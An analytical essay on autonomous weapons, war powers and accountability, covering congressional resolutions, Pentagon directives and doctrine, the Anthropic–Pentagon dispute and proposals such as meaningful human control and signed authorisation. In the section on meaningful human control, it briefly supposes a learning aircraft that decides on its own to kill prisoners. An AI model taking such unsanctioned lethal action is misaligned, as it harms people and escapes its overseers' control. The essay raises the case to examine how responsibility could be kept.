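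The Iran measure was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president, so he could not veto it. But it may not bind him either. A 1983 Supreme Court decision, *INS v. Chadha*, struck down a similar device, and many lawyers think the part of the War Powers Resolution that allows such measures is unconstitutional for the same reason. The Democrat who proposed the measure said it was binding. In The Standard's *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what?*, Scott Anderson of the Brookings Institution said he expected the executive branch to ignore it and was unsure who could sue.

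| | Libya, 2011 | Boat strikes, 2025 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit reached | 20 May | 3 November | 1 May |
| Danger to American forces | Low, with some crewed aircraft but no ground troops | Almost none, according to the administration | Real, with six soldiers killed in one attack |
| Why the limit supposedly did not apply | Limited mission, danger, escalation and means | The law covers only forces in harm's way | A ceasefire had ended the hostilities |
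| What Congress did | The House refused to authorise the operation or restrict its funding | The Senate rejected a resolution to block the strikes | Both chambers voted for withdrawal, with doubtful legal effect |

Congress may have resisted the Iran war partly because Americans were dying in it. But the war was also far larger and more expensive than the boat strikes, and it disrupted the world's energy supply. Comparing the two therefore cannot show how much each factor contributed to the resistance.

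Presidents have also avoided the limit when soldiers were plainly in danger. In Somalia in 1993, the Clinton administration said the fighting was not "sustained". But the argument from distance is more useful to a president than the others because it holds for as long as his weapons outrange the enemy's, while an argument based on a ceasefire fails once the shooting resumes.

Danger to soldiers can also help a president to avoid Congress. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (Gaston, 2019) describes an American attack in March 2016 that killed an estimated 150 people at a training camp in Somalia. The Pentagon said the targets were not covered by Congress's 2001 authorisation to fight those behind the September 11 attacks and their allies. Instead, it said the attack defended American and partner troops on the ground. Removing soldiers would make this justification harder to use, unless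 a president claimed to be defending partners or machines.

### From drones to autonomous weapons

None of these cases shows what happens when a government fights with autonomous weapons. The unmanned aircraft used against the boats were remotely piloted drones, and people chose the targets. Applying these cases to autonomous weapons is an inference, and it is stronger for the law than for public opinion.

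The official who defended the boat strikes made a legal argument based on the distance between Americans and the people they were killing. If that distance is a good reason to exempt a drone whose pilot chooses the boat, it is an equally good reason when a machine chooses.

Autonomy may have less effect on public fears of casualties. Walsh and Schulzke point out that a drone pilot is already completely safe, so making the drone autonomous cannot make him safer. This is true of aircraft, but infantry still have to enter buildings and hold ground. If autonomous machines could do that work, they would remove a danger that drones have not.

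*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey asked about six military uses of artificial intelligence that differed in whether they were lethal and how much people controlled them. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. A government that replaced its soldiers with such weapons might face fewer questions about casualties but more about the weapons.

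Experiments suggest that a government could answer some of these questions by pointing to a good safety record. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans, people's attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether they believed the weapons made more mistakes than those under human control. PRC Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected support in a similar way in all four countries, but it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support was higher overall in China.

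These experiments measured what people think of a weapon, and someone can dislike a weapon without asking why the country is at war. Research on blame can have a similar limitation. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied how autonomous a system was and asked Americans how much they blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. A president's need to explain the war depends more on whether voters blame him, and he might even benefit if they blamed the operator.

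### Should soldiers bear risks to keep leaders honest?

Even if safer weapons weaken democratic pressure, it does not follow that armies should avoid them. Bradley Strawser defends his Principle of Unnecessary Risk, which Walsh and Schulzke summarise as a duty not to expose military personnel to avoidable danger. Few people would want an army to send a soldier to defuse a bomb if a robot could do it. By the same reasoning, an army that can carry out a justified attack with a drone should not send a pilot.

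A critic who called the risk to soldiers necessary because it makes leaders think harder and explain more would be treating soldiers as hostages for their government's good behaviour. They would be dying so that politicians felt obliged to explain the war, and the record of Vietnam and Iraq suggests that the explanations might not be honest anyway.

Strawser's principle does not change a government's duty to explain a war. It concerns how an army should carry out a justified mission, and a safe way of fighting does not show that the mission is justified. Someone can consistently hold that a government must use drones to protect its soldiers and must ask its legislature before doing so.

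Zach Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu welcome a lower barrier to war in some cases. Governments often refuse to stop atrocities abroad because they fear losing soldiers where they have little to gain. After 18 Americans died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, the United States withdrew from Somalia, and the following year it did not intervene to stop the genocide in Rwanda. Unmanned weapons might make such interventions easier. Beauchamp and Savulescu also expect soldiers who are not in danger to show more restraint, since they don't have to shoot first to save themselves.

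The 2015 experiment gives this hope limited support. People were more willing to stop mass killings with drones than with ground troops, but no more willing than with crewed aircraft, which governments already have. Aircraft of any kind could also have stopped only some of the killing in Rwanda, where many killers used machetes.

The benefit and the danger can occur in the same war, as they did in Libya. The operation's stated purpose was to protect civilians, and the low risk to Americans probably made it easier to begin. But the administration then cited that low risk as a reason not to ask Congress whether to continue. Libya later fell into civil war, and a vote would have forced the president to say what he expected to happen after Gaddafi fell. Even a war for a good cause therefore needs an explanation, because people can agree that civilians need protection and still doubt that bombing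 will protect them for long.

### Money, retaliation and foreign deaths

If soldiers' deaths no longer make leaders explain a war, its financial cost might. Kant counted money among the burdens of war. The Week reported that the Iran war's estimated cost of more than a trillion dollars alarmed members of Congress, and rising energy prices affected people who had no relatives in the armed forces. But governments can borrow to pay for a war, which postpones the cost until another government is in office. Small campaigns with unmanned aircraft may also never become expensive enough for voters to notice, so money is more likely to deter an invasion than attacks on a few boats each month.

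A war that puts no soldier at risk can still endanger civilians at home, and they would want to know why. The government therefore has a stronger reason to explain the war when the enemy can retaliate. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) uses a standard theory of bargaining that helps show how costs restrain governments. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two states are disputing territory worth 100 units, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20. War is then worth 30 to each side, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives the first state between 30 and 70.

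If unmanned weapons reduce the first state's costs to 5, war becomes worth 45 to it. It will then reject divisions it would have accepted before, and the range of acceptable settlements shrinks from 40 units to 25. If the enemy can retaliate with drones and push the cost back up to 20, the original range returns. The risk of retaliation therefore gives leaders a reason for caution and citizens a reason to question them, but that risk is absent when the targets cannot hit back, as with the people on the boats.

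Megan Braun and Daniel Brunstetter predict a similar pattern, according to Walsh and Schulzke's earlier study. They think drones may make major wars less likely, because a state can carry out small strikes instead, but may also make those small strikes more common. If they are right, the attacks that become more common would be those that cost the least money and risk the least retaliation, so leaders would have the least need to explain them.

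Such campaigns still kill foreigners. Some evidence suggests that the public cares about these deaths, and cares more when the weapons are accurate. Walsh (2013), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, argues that people who hear that a weapon is precise expect it to spare civilians, and are less tolerant when it kills them. A government that promotes autonomous weapons as more accurate than soldiers could therefore face harder questions after each mistake.

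Congress has also acted over a war in which few Americans were in danger. In 2019 it voted to end US involvement in Yemen, which consisted mainly of intelligence and logistical support for a Saudi-led air campaign. Many of the resolution's supporters spoke about bombed civilians and famine. Others were angry about the Saudi government's murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, so the vote did not reflect concern for Yemenis alone. Because the president vetoed the resolution, it had no direct effect. Still, the vote shows that legislators can demand an explanation for a war even when no American soldiers are dying in it.

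Foreign deaths still put pressure on a government less dependably than the deaths of its soldiers. A dead soldier's family, neighbours and comrades can vote and speak to reporters, and nobody disputes that his death was a loss to the country. The government can call a dead foreigner an enemy, as it has with the people on the boats, and many citizens will then feel that it has nothing to explain. Whether they are right depends on who the dead were, and citizens usually have to rely on the government responsible for the deaths to tell them.

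## Can the public find out why a system killed?

Citizens who want to know why their country killed someone abroad depend largely on the government that did it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that artificial intelligence will make this dependence worse. According to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*, the first box is the national security state, which hides information from the country's adversaries and therefore from most of its citizens. The second is AI, because people find it hard to work out how a system reaches its results and how accurate they are. The book also covers surveillance and cyber operations, so only part of it concerns killing.

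To investigate the death of the farmer whose metal tube an autonomous weapon mistook for a rifle, an outsider would first have to learn that such a weapon was in the area, that no soldier chose the farmer, and what the weapon's camera recorded. All of this may be secret. If the army handed over the images and the software, the investigator would then reach the second box, the software itself. Image-recognition software may contain millions of numerical settings adjusted in training. No single setting stands for "rifle", so an engineer could read them all and still not know why the software classified the tube as a rifle.

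The two problems also make each other worse. Secrecy keeps most independent experts away from the software, and officials who do not understand a system cannot explain it even when they want to. Some autonomous weapons pose only the problem of secrecy. A ship's close-in gun applies rules about speed and course that engineers wrote and could explain to anyone cleared to hear them.

### What each overseer would need to know

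The table applies Deeks's idea to the farmer's death.

| | What they need to know | How secrecy gets in the way | How the technology gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Whether a machine chose the target, and whether it has happened before | Members may never hear that autonomy played a part | It is hard to tell one bad weapon from a bad design |
| Courts | Whether anyone broke the law or was careless | The government can withhold evidence as a state secret | Judges must decide whether anyone could have foreseen the error |
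| Inspectors general | What the testers and operators did | The defense secretary can stop some inquiries | Everyone may have followed the rules and the weapon may still have failed |
| Government lawyers | Before the attack, what the weapon is likely to hit | Contractors may not share their data | Past tests may not predict behaviour in a new place |
| Allies | Whether helping would involve them in unlawful killing | The United States may not share the details | They cannot check claims about accuracy without the software |
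| The press | Who died, and who or what chose them | Sources risk prison | A source may leak a record without being able to interpret it |

Congress has the most power of these, but in Deeks's account it may not know which incidents to investigate, because legislators may not learn what made a weapon fail, how autonomous it was or whether its autonomy contributed to civilian deaths. They may also prefer not to ask, because both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China. Patel (2025) reviews the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and finds this part of the argument convincing.

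Congress's auditors have since shown that they can get some answers. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the teams had at least begun to follow the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. But officials on four projects said their requirements did not match those principles, and three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. If nobody does, the record an investigator later needs may not exist. The Pentagon office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The review describes how the department builds its systems and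 does not explain any particular death.

Courts can compel the government to produce evidence, but they often accept its reasons for refusing. The leading American case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose after a military aircraft crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians who died sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. After the Air Force declassified it in the 1990s, a daughter of one of the dead men found that it described an engine fire and missing heat shields but almost nothing about the secret equipment. A family suing over a faulty autonomous weapon could face the same refusal, and judges might find the weapon's software harder to understand than an aircraft engine.

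Judges have sometimes deferred less to the government. In 2011 an American drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist, in Yemen. The *New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union sued to obtain the Justice Department's legal advice about killing him. In 2014 an appeals court ordered the department to release part of it, because officials had already defended the same reasoning in public. The public could then read the legal argument, though most of the evidence against al-Awlaki stayed secret.

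Government lawyers and inspectors general can work inside the first box, official secrecy. The second, the opacity of AI, causes them difficulty even before an attack, when a lawyer has to advise on whether using a weapon would be lawful. Deeks expects lawyers to struggle to trace the data that trained a system, especially if a private contractor did the training. Lawyers also need to be able to give unwelcome advice. At a panel on Deeks's book, the Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman said that Trump's treatment of officials who displease him had stopped executive lawyers from acting as a check, Virginia Law Weekly reported. By law, the defense secretary can also stop the department's inspector general from pursuing certain sensitive inquiries, though he must tell Congress. Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

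Allies can withhold help if they don't like what they learn. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats because it thought the American strikes were unlawful. Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed the report. If the report was right, Britain put pressure on the United States, and people in both countries heard about it only from journalists.

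Reporters need different information than courts or auditors do. It is often easier to establish that a killing was a mistake than to find out why it happened. The *New York Times* cleared the driver killed in Kabul by tracing his errands, without needing to know anything about the drone. It later sued for the military's video of the attack and obtained it. Reporters could show the same way that the farmer was only a farmer, even if no engineer understood the weapon that killed him.

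### Is the second box really new?

Lederman also asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, is fundamentally different from the secret methods that intelligence agencies already use. Few members of Congress could have evaluated a satellite or a code-breaking technique. A human analyst's mind is also hard to inspect, and when she explains her judgment she may be rationalising it.

The strike on the school in Minab supports him up to a point. People chose that target, and secrecy alone has kept the public from an explanation, since the Pentagon still has not released its findings. The second box would matter more if a machine had chosen the school, because even an investigator with full access could then find that no person had ever considered the building.

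Patel, who helps run the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, accepts that both boxes exist but doubts that reporting to Congress, Deeks's main remedy, would open them. Existing reporting rules assume a separate, identifiable decision, such as sending troops abroad. Command software may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions, and someone would have to choose which ones to report. Legislators and their staff might not have the expertise to use the reports. Patel also thinks the military might offer only boilerplate if it explained its use of AI to the public, as Deeks recommends.

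Patel thinks the government could disclose more than it says it can. Congress requires it to review important opinions of its secret surveillance court for release, and the redacted versions have shown the public how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. But those opinions come from judges who had already required the government to explain itself. No court routinely reviews attacks abroad, so there may be no comparable document to release after a weapon kills someone.

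### The rules the public can read

Deeks observes that only the executive branch has set substantive rules for its own use of AI in national security. For autonomous weapons, the main one is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which anyone can download. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the 2023 revision was meant to make the directive clear "both inside and outside the Pentagon", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He added that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

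Patel complains that the directive does not define "appropriate" or say who should define it. It also does not say how the department would decide who was accountable if the use of a weapon broke the laws of war. In 2018, American diplomats had explained the vague wording by telling other governments that the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship from missiles leaves less time for judgment than a weapon searching for tanks. But a citizen cannot tell from the directive alone whether a given attack complied with it. She would also need to know what level of judgment the department had considered appropriate for that weapon, and the department need not publish its reviews.

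The directive also leaves out software that is not part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this exclusion makes less sense as software takes over the choice of what to strike. It proposes treating any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, even if the munition is an ordinary drone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants a more modest update. If the Pentagon did not apply the directive to such software, the software could choose targets and the only public rule on autonomy would not cover that choice.

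The public can read much less of the military's thinking about targeting. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how its forces choose targets, without telling anyone outside. The change became known only when Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June, in an article carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop, and an expected change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

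The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" that it does not provide. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true now even if the doctrine prepares for something else. The document is not classified, so the usual reason for secrecy is weaker. The military has published earlier editions, sometimes after requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. A debate about whether machines should initiate attacks would be most useful before the armed forces buy them, but citizens could not hold it in April because they did not know the plan had changed.

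In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive as well. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS dates to 5 June, allowed 90 days, so the update was due on 3 September. Officials were still revising the directive after talks in Geneva early that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article based on reporting by the *Washington Post*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update since, so the 2023 text remains the policy that the public can hold it to. (The department might have finished a new version without releasing it, as it did with the doctrine.)

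Trump's memorandum has already reduced one source of information by rescinding President Biden's memorandum of October 2024. Biden's had required agencies to inventory AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety every year. It also required officials overseeing AI to write annual reports, with unclassified versions for the public as far as practicable. Patel had hoped to build on both requirements. Trump asked for a new policy with "reporting requirements" and ordered a classified annex, but did not say that the public should see any of the reports. His section on accountability makes commanders responsible for protecting Americans' speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention accounting for people whom a weapon wrongly kills.

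The new Autonomous Warfare Command may give Congress a better chance to demand answers. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A four-star officer will lead it. Creating a command of this kind requires legislation, and officials plan to consult Congress about its powers by the end of December. Congress could also withhold funding until it learns how the command would investigate wrongful deaths. The Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group had a budget of $225 million, and the department asked for roughly $54 billion for 2027, according to CSIS.

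However, the officials organising the command have considered what to do if Congress does not pass a law. In a 30 November memo reported by Vincent, they wrote that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A secretary can lawfully delegate powers he already has, so this need not be a plan to evade Congress, but it could let much of the work begin before legislators approve the command. The public knows about the option only because someone gave the memo to a reporter.

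### Soldiers and machines as witnesses

Leaks like this one depend on people, and autonomous weapons reduce the number of people who see a killing at close range. The public learned about My Lai because soldiers talked about it. A soldier can refuse an order, report a crime, testify at a trial or call a journalist. He can also lie or say nothing to protect his comrades. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

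In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct objectively and report violations. Soldiers who knew that a robot was recording them might commit fewer crimes. The recordings could also be more reliable than testimony from soldiers, who may want to protect their friends or careers and may forget details before a trial.

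But an impartial record can still be wrong. If a weapon mistakes the farmer for a fighter, it will record that it killed a fighter. A second robot with the same software would probably make the same mistake. Arkin's proposal works better for watching soldiers than for checking the robots, unless the record includes the original images and a person looks at them.

The public also learns nothing from a record that the army keeps secret. On 12 July 2007 the crews of two American helicopters killed about a dozen people in Baghdad, including a photographer and a driver who worked for Reuters. A helicopter's camera recorded the attack. Reuters requested the video under the Freedom of Information Act but did not get it. The public saw it only in 2010, when WikiLeaks published a copy leaked by Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst. A court-martial later sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison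 for a much larger leak of secret material, and she spent seven years in custody.

The video also reveals some of the reasons for the attack, because it recorded what the crews said. They identify weapons among the group, mistake a camera for a weapon, and ask permission to fire. An autonomous weapon would leave images and probability scores, but no conversation showing what anyone believed.

Engineers can run the attack again, but only if the army saves the images and the exact version of the software before an update overwrites it. They can then remove the tube from the picture, or replace it with a rake, and see whether the weapon still identifies a fighter. Such tests would not produce a justification, but they could show whether the tube caused the mistake and whether other farmers are in danger. Nobody can repeat a soldier's decision in this way, which weakens the idea that AI is always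 harder to examine than a person.

In the United States, the armed forces would normally hold these records, and contractors might hold some. Congress can subpoena the records, and a court can order their release. Anyone, including a family abroad, may request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government can withhold properly classified material, and challenging a refusal takes money and often years. The *New York Times* had to sue for the Pentagon assessments of civilian casualties that Azmat Khan studied.

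A defence bill before the Senate in 2026 would require autonomous weapons to "maintain records of target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving these weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor when the NOTUS article was published. These provisions would make it much harder for the military to say that no record existed, but they would not entitle victims' families to see the records.

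Records therefore supplement human witnesses but cannot replace them, since someone has to know that a record exists and care enough to ask for it. AI may make that person easier to silence. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor on the same panel as Lederman, warned that a president could use AI to monitor workers throughout the executive branch for compliance with his priorities. An army that had fewer soldiers at the scene and watched its staff more closely would have fewer potential whistleblowers, each at greater risk.

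### Can a supplier's terms replace public debate?

Companies that sell AI to the armed forces can also refuse to allow some uses of it. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected the Pentagon's demand that it allow every lawful use of its products. It insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. NDTV reported that Anthropic also maintained that humans should make the final decision to use force.

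Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a company dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage American systems. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military used Anthropic's tools in it.

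Anthropic challenged the government in two lawsuits. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law, reasoning that possible financial harm to one company did not outweigh the military's control over its technology during a war. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned how the government may treat a supplier. Neither court considered whether fully autonomous weapons are acceptable.

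Each side had a reasonable point. The supplier may know better than the buyer where its product fails, and it should not have to sell a system for a use it considers unsafe. The public also learned something useful from Anthropic's refusal, which showed that a company already supplying the armed forces did not trust its own models with this task. But nobody elected Anthropic, and it answers to its owners. If a democratic government decides after open debate that a weapon is necessary, a company should not be able to overrule that decision for everyone.

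The Pentagon's position would be stronger if such a debate had taken place. The Pentagon told Anthropic to leave decisions about the use of force to the government, and within weeks it approved a doctrine in which AI is expected to initiate attacks, without disclosing this to the public. Citizens who disliked the idea had no chance to object through their representatives.

Trump's June memorandum made it harder for suppliers to act as a check. It told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company therefore could not withdraw a model already in use, even if it had safety concerns. This makes military sense, because soldiers could die if a supplier switched off their software during a battle. A company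 can still decline to sell its model. But it may not know how the military is using a model it has sold, and agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

Deeks has become more pessimistic about technology companies because they seem less interested in ethics than when she began the book. Patel never expected much from them, because they eagerly promote military AI and oppose regulation. Companies may also make military AI harder to scrutinize by refusing to share their data or exaggerating how well their systems work.

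Another supplier can also accept terms that the first one refused. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published only part of the contract. Under the published wording, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at the time, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limit. The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate" human judgment but does not define it.

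## Which proposals would keep someone answerable?

A rule requiring "appropriate" human judgment does not settle who must answer when a weapon kills the wrong person. A better proposal would name someone answerable for the killing and give the public reasons that people can examine and reject, but few proposals do both.

### Meaningful human control

The most popular demand is for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It is popular partly because governments can read what they like into it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it precise. They started from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an act if their way of deciding on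 it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to people and machines working together, and set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one of those people understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

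Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon or approve each attack, so a weapon that nobody is watching could be under control if people had prepared its use well enough. Approval also doesn't guarantee meaningful control, since an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target may provide none.

A loitering munition, which flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it and explodes, is a good test. Suppose an officer wants to protect her side's pilots and sends one to search a valley for the radars that guide enemy anti-aircraft missiles. She also has good reason to spare the radar at a civilian airport, and to spare a military radar if attacking it would destroy the clinic next door. The munition recognises radars by their signals, so it can tell the military ones from the civilian one, but it cannot detect the clinic. It therefore tracks some of her reasons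 but not her reason to protect the clinic. She could use a munition with a better sensor, or confine this one to a part of the valley with no civilians, where the reason it cannot track will not arise.

Tracing requires one person both to understand the munition and to accept responsibility for the deaths it causes. The officer meets this condition if she has seen the test results, understands that the munition cannot detect the clinic and accepts that she will have to answer for any deaths. She does not meet it if the manufacturer told her only that the weapon was "precise". The condition also fails if an engineer understands the munition but regards the deaths as the army's business, while the officer accepts responsibility without understanding the munition.

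This condition would also rule out the aircraft that keeps learning after its tests and later decides to kill prisoners, because nobody understands well enough what it might do. Armies could not use it, so the responsibility gap would disappear.

However, tracing ensures only that someone could answer for a death, and does not require the army to say who. Tracking has a similar limit, because the reasons it concerns may be secret. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2020) discusses whose reasons should count when a car partly drives itself. It places reasons on a scale from the driver's immediate plans to the distant aims of society. In war, the officer's plan to destroy a radar is close to what the munition does, while the citizens' reasons for fighting are far from it. The munition could follow her plan perfectly even if nobody had explained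 the war to the citizens.

### Certifying the weapon

Heller rejects the assumption that keeping a person in control improves an attack. He argues that an operator who can override a reliable machine may make things worse, because soldiers can judge badly under stress. He proposes human certification instead, in which people would judge beforehand whether a weapon can comply with the laws of war in its intended conditions. A certified weapon could then attack without supervision.

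The certifiers of the loitering munition would test how often it mistook civilian radars for military ones, and might allow its use only away from occupied buildings. The officer would have to check that the valley met those terms. After a bad strike, an investigator could ask the certifiers whether their tests were good enough, and the officer whether she had followed the certificate. This arrangement is closer to meaningful human control than Heller's criticism suggests, because a certifier who understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for approving it could satisfy the tracing condition.

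Certification has not always kept individuals answerable in civil aviation. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A committee of the House of Representatives gave the public a long account of what had gone wrong, but prosecutors tried only one person, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. An army could keep its certificates and its failures secret, and in wartime it would be under pressure to certify weapons quickly. A certificate would also be poor evidence about a weapon whose software had changed since the tests.

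### A name on the order

Another proposal is to require senior people to sign for the use of autonomous weapons. Before the munition searched the valley, an officer would sign for the deployment and record its area, hours, permitted targets and expected risk to civilians. A minister would sign for the policy of using such weapons. Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" is an extreme version, in which the signer accepts blame for whatever happens. Directive 3000.09 already requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, so requiring signed approval is feasible.

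British banks have worked under a comparable rule since 2016. Each bank must make named senior managers responsible for its main activities, and regulators can punish a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023 and published its reasons. Abarca had not written the software, but the regulator faulted him for not making sure the supplier was ready.

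The British government had first planned to presume managers responsible unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped the presumption before it took effect. An officer who signs for a weapon should likewise answer for what she could have checked. Punishing her for a fault that nobody could have found would be unfair even if she had agreed to it. It might also do harm, because careful officers would refuse to sign and leave the job to reckless ones. (Opponents of the weapons might reply that if no careful officer will sign, the army should not use them.)

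It is easier to justify making someone explain a death for which she is not to blame than punishing her for it. A surgeon whose patient dies on the operating table owes the family an account even if she did nothing wrong. This makes Reed's idea of "imputed accountability", which is assigned without first proving fault, more acceptable than it sounds. Reed argues for a mechanism that could assign it when the harm exceeds what any individual can answer for, forensic accountability is unreliable, and political accountability partly fails. Whoever is held accountable would have to explain the death but would not automatically be guilty of it. That goes further than Crootof's war torts, under which a state could pay without naming anyone.

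An explanation from someone who knows nothing about the attack would be worthless. Whoever has to answer needs access to the weapon's records and the power to order an investigation. A captain without either would become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

Accepting responsibility should also have consequences. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in April 1982, three days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. An official inquiry later published a report finding that the government was not to blame for the invasion. General McKenzie said he was fully responsible for the Kabul drone strike but kept his command until he retired the following spring. Both men accepted responsibility, but Carrington's resignation is the better model, because someone who expects to lose her post over a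 bad deployment has a strong reason to ask questions before she approves it.

### Control by legislators and voters

Deeks's main remedy is to make the executive report to Congress. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023) suggests that the law on secret foreign operations could be a model for regulating the riskiest uses of AI. Under that law, the president must approve each operation in a written finding and tell selected members of Congress about it. If Congress applied the same procedure to a new autonomous weapon, the president would have to approve its use and defend the decision to legislators who could cut off funding.

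The procedure identifies the president as the person responsible, but a president can weaken it, as the history of covert action shows. In December 1985 Ronald Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved the CIA's help with an arms shipment to Iran, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later tore it up. In 1991 Congress prohibited retroactive findings. Legislators who receive a finding must usually keep it secret, so voters may learn nothing from it unless the military also explains itself in public, as Deeks recommends.

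*The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a collection edited by Thomas Christian Bächle and Jascha Bareis, includes a proposal to extend human control from military operations to democratic governance. The officer would still choose the valley, but citizens and their representatives would have a say in whether the army should have such munitions, what it may use them for and when it must stop using them. They would need at least three kinds of information, and the military has a reasonable objection to publishing each.

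| | What publication would require | The military objection | A possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Error rates in different conditions, the number of trials, and new results after major updates | Enemies would learn when the weapon fails | Publish overall error rates and let cleared outside experts check the details |
| Rules of use | Permitted targets, places and times, and who can stop an attack | Enemies would shelter where the weapon may not strike | Publish the protections for civilians and withhold technical settings |
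| Strike reports | The date and place, who authorised the deployment, whether a machine chose the target, who died, and the findings of any investigation | Reports could expose sources, tactics and staff | Publish after a fixed delay and name the senior officer who signed |

Test results would be expensive to produce as well as sensitive. To be 95% confident that a weapon errs less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent trials in a row without an error. Comparing the weapon with soldiers takes more trials. If its true error rate is 2% and the soldiers' is 4%, testers would need roughly 1,100 trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The trials would also have to match the conditions in which the army meant to fight. Citizens could learn very little from a published error rate without knowing how many trials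 were run and under what conditions.

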